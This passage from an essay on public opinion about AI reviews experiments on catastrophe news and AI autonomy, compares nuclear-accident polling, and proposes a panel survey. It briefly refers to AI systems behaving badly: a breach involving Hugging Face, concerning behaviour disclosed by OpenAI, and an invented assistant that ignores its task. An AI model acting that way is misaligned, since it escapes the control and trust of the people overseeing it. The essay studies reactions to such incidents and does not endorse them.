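The catastrophe articles probably made people more worried about losing control of AI than they would otherwise have been, even though the last row shows a slight fall in their agreement. The researchers used different questions before and after, and the later ones were more extreme, so agreement fell in every group. One later question asked whether humans might no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell less in the catastrophe group than in the other groups, where it fell by about 0.35 among people who had read about language models and about 0.72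 among those who had read about recommendation systems. Hou and colleagues tested only the change within the catastrophe group and found it inconclusive.

The articles had little or no effect on how responsible people held users and developers for harm, or on an overall measure of whether they thought AI would replace human workers. For 12 of the 13 outcomes, the evidence favoured no meaningful difference between articles with and without human-like wording. The evidence for the remaining outcome was inconclusive.

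Reading about one danger does not seem to reduce concern about others. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Stories about existential risk raised participants' concern about catastrophe without lowering their concern about more immediate harms.

### An assistant that sets its own goals

Feeling threatened by AI is different from wanting to ban it. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that measured both among 2,702 Americans. Participants read about an invented assistant called Corion. In the autonomous version, Corion turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room and decided to read about wind instead of doing calculations. In the sentient version, it felt intense pleasure at the breeze. Other participants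 read that Corion could do neither. All participants then rated how harmful AI in general might be and said whether they supported bans on advanced forms of it, such as a global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of autonomy on perceived threat | Effect of autonomy on support for bans | Effect of sentience on perceived threat | Effect of sentience on support for bans |
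|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Higher | None detected | – | – |
| 2 | 256 | – | – | Higher | Higher |
| 3 | 741 | Higher | None detected | None detected | Lower |
| 4 | 1,451 | Higher | None detected | None detected | None detected |

Autonomy made AI seem slightly more threatening each time. The effect was 0.28 standard deviations in the first experiment, and the published statistics imply about 0.24 in the third and 0.11 in the fourth, the largest experiment. The results for sentience conflict, because it made AI seem more threatening only in the experiment that did not mention autonomy. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that readers may assume a sentient machine is also autonomous unless they are told otherwise, which would explain the difference.

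Fear of AI may still increase support for restrictions. People who felt more threatened were also more likely to support bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. If a rise in fear increased support for bans at that rate, an effect of 0.11 on threat would become an effect of about 0.06 on support for bans, which is probably too small for even the largest experiment to detect. The result might also have been different if Corion had hurt someone in the story instead of just reading about the wind.

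### What an hour cannot show

Hou and colleagues' sessions lasted 38 minutes on average. People who have just read about Hinton's fears will have them in mind when a survey asks about AI, and may also guess what the researchers hope to find. A month later, they will have read other news and used a chatbot for an ordinary task. In the contest between AI and human persuaders, about a seventh of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. If the catastrophe articles' effect faded as much, the fall of 0.40 would shrink to about 0.06, or 1.5 points on a 0–100 scale, which is too small for most polls to detect.

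A real accident could also have a larger effect than any article. News outlets would cover it for weeks, friends would discuss it, and governments might hold inquiries that brought it back into the headlines a year later. But companies would give their side of the story, and politicians would tell their supporters what to think of it. An experiment in which people read a single article leaves out all of this, so it could overestimate or underestimate the effect of a real accident.

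### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

American opinion of nuclear power was already worsening before the first of the industry's three famous accidents, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. In 1976, 48% of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants and 31% were opposed, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reports that in October 1978, the pollster Harris found 56% against having a plant in their own community and 35% in favour, a sharp reversal of its earlier findings. Someone who compared only 1976 with 1980 would wrongly attribute some of this decline to the accident.

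After the accident, 42% said it had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and another 42% said it had not affected their opinion. Resources calls the overall reaction mild and explains that people interpreted the accident according to their existing views. Supporters could point out that the emergency systems had worked and nobody was hurt, while opponents thought that only luck had prevented a catastrophe. People could interpret the Hugging Face breach in the same two ways.

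Accounts differ on how support for nuclear power changed after Three Mile Island. NBC Philadelphia's *Pro- or anti-nuke?* describes support as dropping after the accident and falling further after the much deadlier explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in 1986. But *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, by Bisconti Research, a polling firm that specializes in nuclear energy, says that support for building more plants took three years to fall. It says this was because people thought the country needed the plants in 1979, when the Iranian revolution had caused an energy crisis, but no longer thought so by 1982. The accounts may differ only because they rely on different poll questions, since NBC Philadelphia also warns that levels of support depend greatly on the wording.

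Poll questions asked repeatedly are a better guide to the long run. The table uses a Los Angeles Times report, *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says* (1999), the American Nuclear Society's *America's voting public shows inertia on climate change*, and Bisconti Research's *May 2021 National Public Opinion Survey* (2021). Its last row combines a summary in the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Energy and Public Opinion* with Bisconti Research's *Public Opinion 2026* (2026).

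| Americans' answer | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Supports nuclear energy (Associated Press) | 55%, 1989 | 45%, 1999 |
| Supports nuclear power (Stanford and Resources for the Future) | 33%, 2013 | 44%, 2024 |
| Gives nuclear plants a high safety rating (Bisconti Research) | 47%, 2020 | 57%, 2021 |
| Favours nuclear energy (Bisconti Research) | About half, 1980s and 1990s | 77%, 2026 |

Support fell by 10 points between 1989 and 1999, a decade without another accident on the scale of Chernobyl. Fear of accidents does not explain the fall, because half of Americans expected a serious one at an American plant in both years. Yet the alarm was not brief either. The rise in safety ratings in 2021 was the first significant recovery since the accident at Fukushima, Japan, ten years earlier. (These figures do not show how far opinion had fallen in 2011, because none of the repeated questions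 has a reading from just before the accident.)

Neither side's prediction fits this record very well. Three accidents did not turn Americans against nuclear power permanently, and a large majority now favours it. But people were slow to regain confidence in its safety, so the accidents did affect opinion for some time. Bisconti Research thinks that people judge plants to be safer when they think the country needs the energy. If so, opinion after an accident depends partly on circumstances unrelated to the accident.

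Opinion also differed by party. Gallup (2019) found that 65% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats favoured nuclear energy, while the country as a whole split 49% to 49%. The accidents may not have caused the gap between the parties.

Policies can outlast the alarm that produced them, because a law stays in force until someone repeals it. Within months of the Fukushima accident, Germany decided to close all its nuclear reactors, and it shut the last of them in 2023. The executive in Russell's story expected a disaster to lead to regulation, which could last in the same way.

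### From reactors to chatbots

Some of this probably applies to AI. People will interpret an accident through what they already think of AI companies, and opinion of AI was getting worse before the incidents of 2026, as opinion of nuclear power was before Three Mile Island. Perceived need may also matter. Most Americans think their country has to compete with China in AI, which could limit the effect of an accident, as the energy crisis may have done in 1979.

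One large difference between AI and nuclear power is that many people use AI every week, whereas most people's impressions of nuclear power came from the news. Hundreds of uneventful conversations with AI may affect their opinions more than a report about a breach. I expect this to make alarm about AI fade faster, at least among regular users. But familiarity could make alarm last longer if an accident involved the assistant people had on their phones.

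A nuclear accident is also tied to a particular place and date. After Three Mile Island, television could show the cooling towers and the evacuated neighbours for decades. The Hugging Face breach happened on servers, which are hard to picture. Data centres are easier to picture, but opposition to them has mostly had other causes.

AI incidents are also much more frequent than nuclear accidents. The three accidents took place over 32 years, whereas OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour in a single week in September 2026. This favours the prediction that alarm will become routine. Companies also replace their models every few months, so, unlike the owner of a reactor, they can say that the one that misbehaved no longer exists.

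### Asking the same people before and after

To settle the question, researchers need a panel survey, which puts the same questions to the same people several times. They cannot predict accidents, so the survey would have to be already running when one happened. For example, they could interview people every three months, add a round in the week after a major incident, and compare answers a month, six months, a year and two years later.

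Suppose that 50% of the panel want strict controls on AI before an accident and 60% want them a week later. If the figure is still 59% after two years, the change has lasted, whereas 51% would mean that it has mostly faded. A figure of 55% could mean that half the increase had faded across the whole panel, or that Democrats had stayed at 60% while Republicans had returned to 50%. Separate polls could also show that party split, but only a panel can show whether the same individuals changed their minds and then changed back.

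Interviewing the same people each time also makes small changes easier to detect, because much of the difference between two ordinary polls comes from who happens to be in each. If we assume that people's answers in two rounds of a panel have a correlation of 0.7, researchers could detect a three-point change with about 1,230 people. Reuters/Ipsos would need 4,100 people in each of its polls to detect the same change.

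Researchers need several survey rounds from before the accident, or they could repeat the mistake of blaming Three Mile Island for a decline that had already begun. If support for controls had been rising by half a point a month, 3 points of a 5-point rise in the six months after an accident would probably have happened anyway. Interviewers should ask about the accident at the end of each interview, so that the reminder does not make people's other answers more alarmed.

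Panel members who answer questions about AI every three months may start paying more attention to it, and those who find the subject dull may drop out. Interviewing some new people in each round would help reveal both problems. Finding a comparison group is harder because nearly everyone hears about a major accident at once. Researchers could compare people who happened to answer just before the news with those who answered just after, or run the same panel in a country where the accident got little coverage, but neither comparison would work for effects that take years.

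Annenberg may already have a suitable panel. Its two 2026 rounds questioned mostly the same people, and both came before OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. Two rounds are too few to establish a trend, and it is too late to measure the immediate reaction. But if Annenberg asked the same people the same questions in 2027 and 2028, it could show whether those who became more worried about AI after July 2026 stayed more worried.
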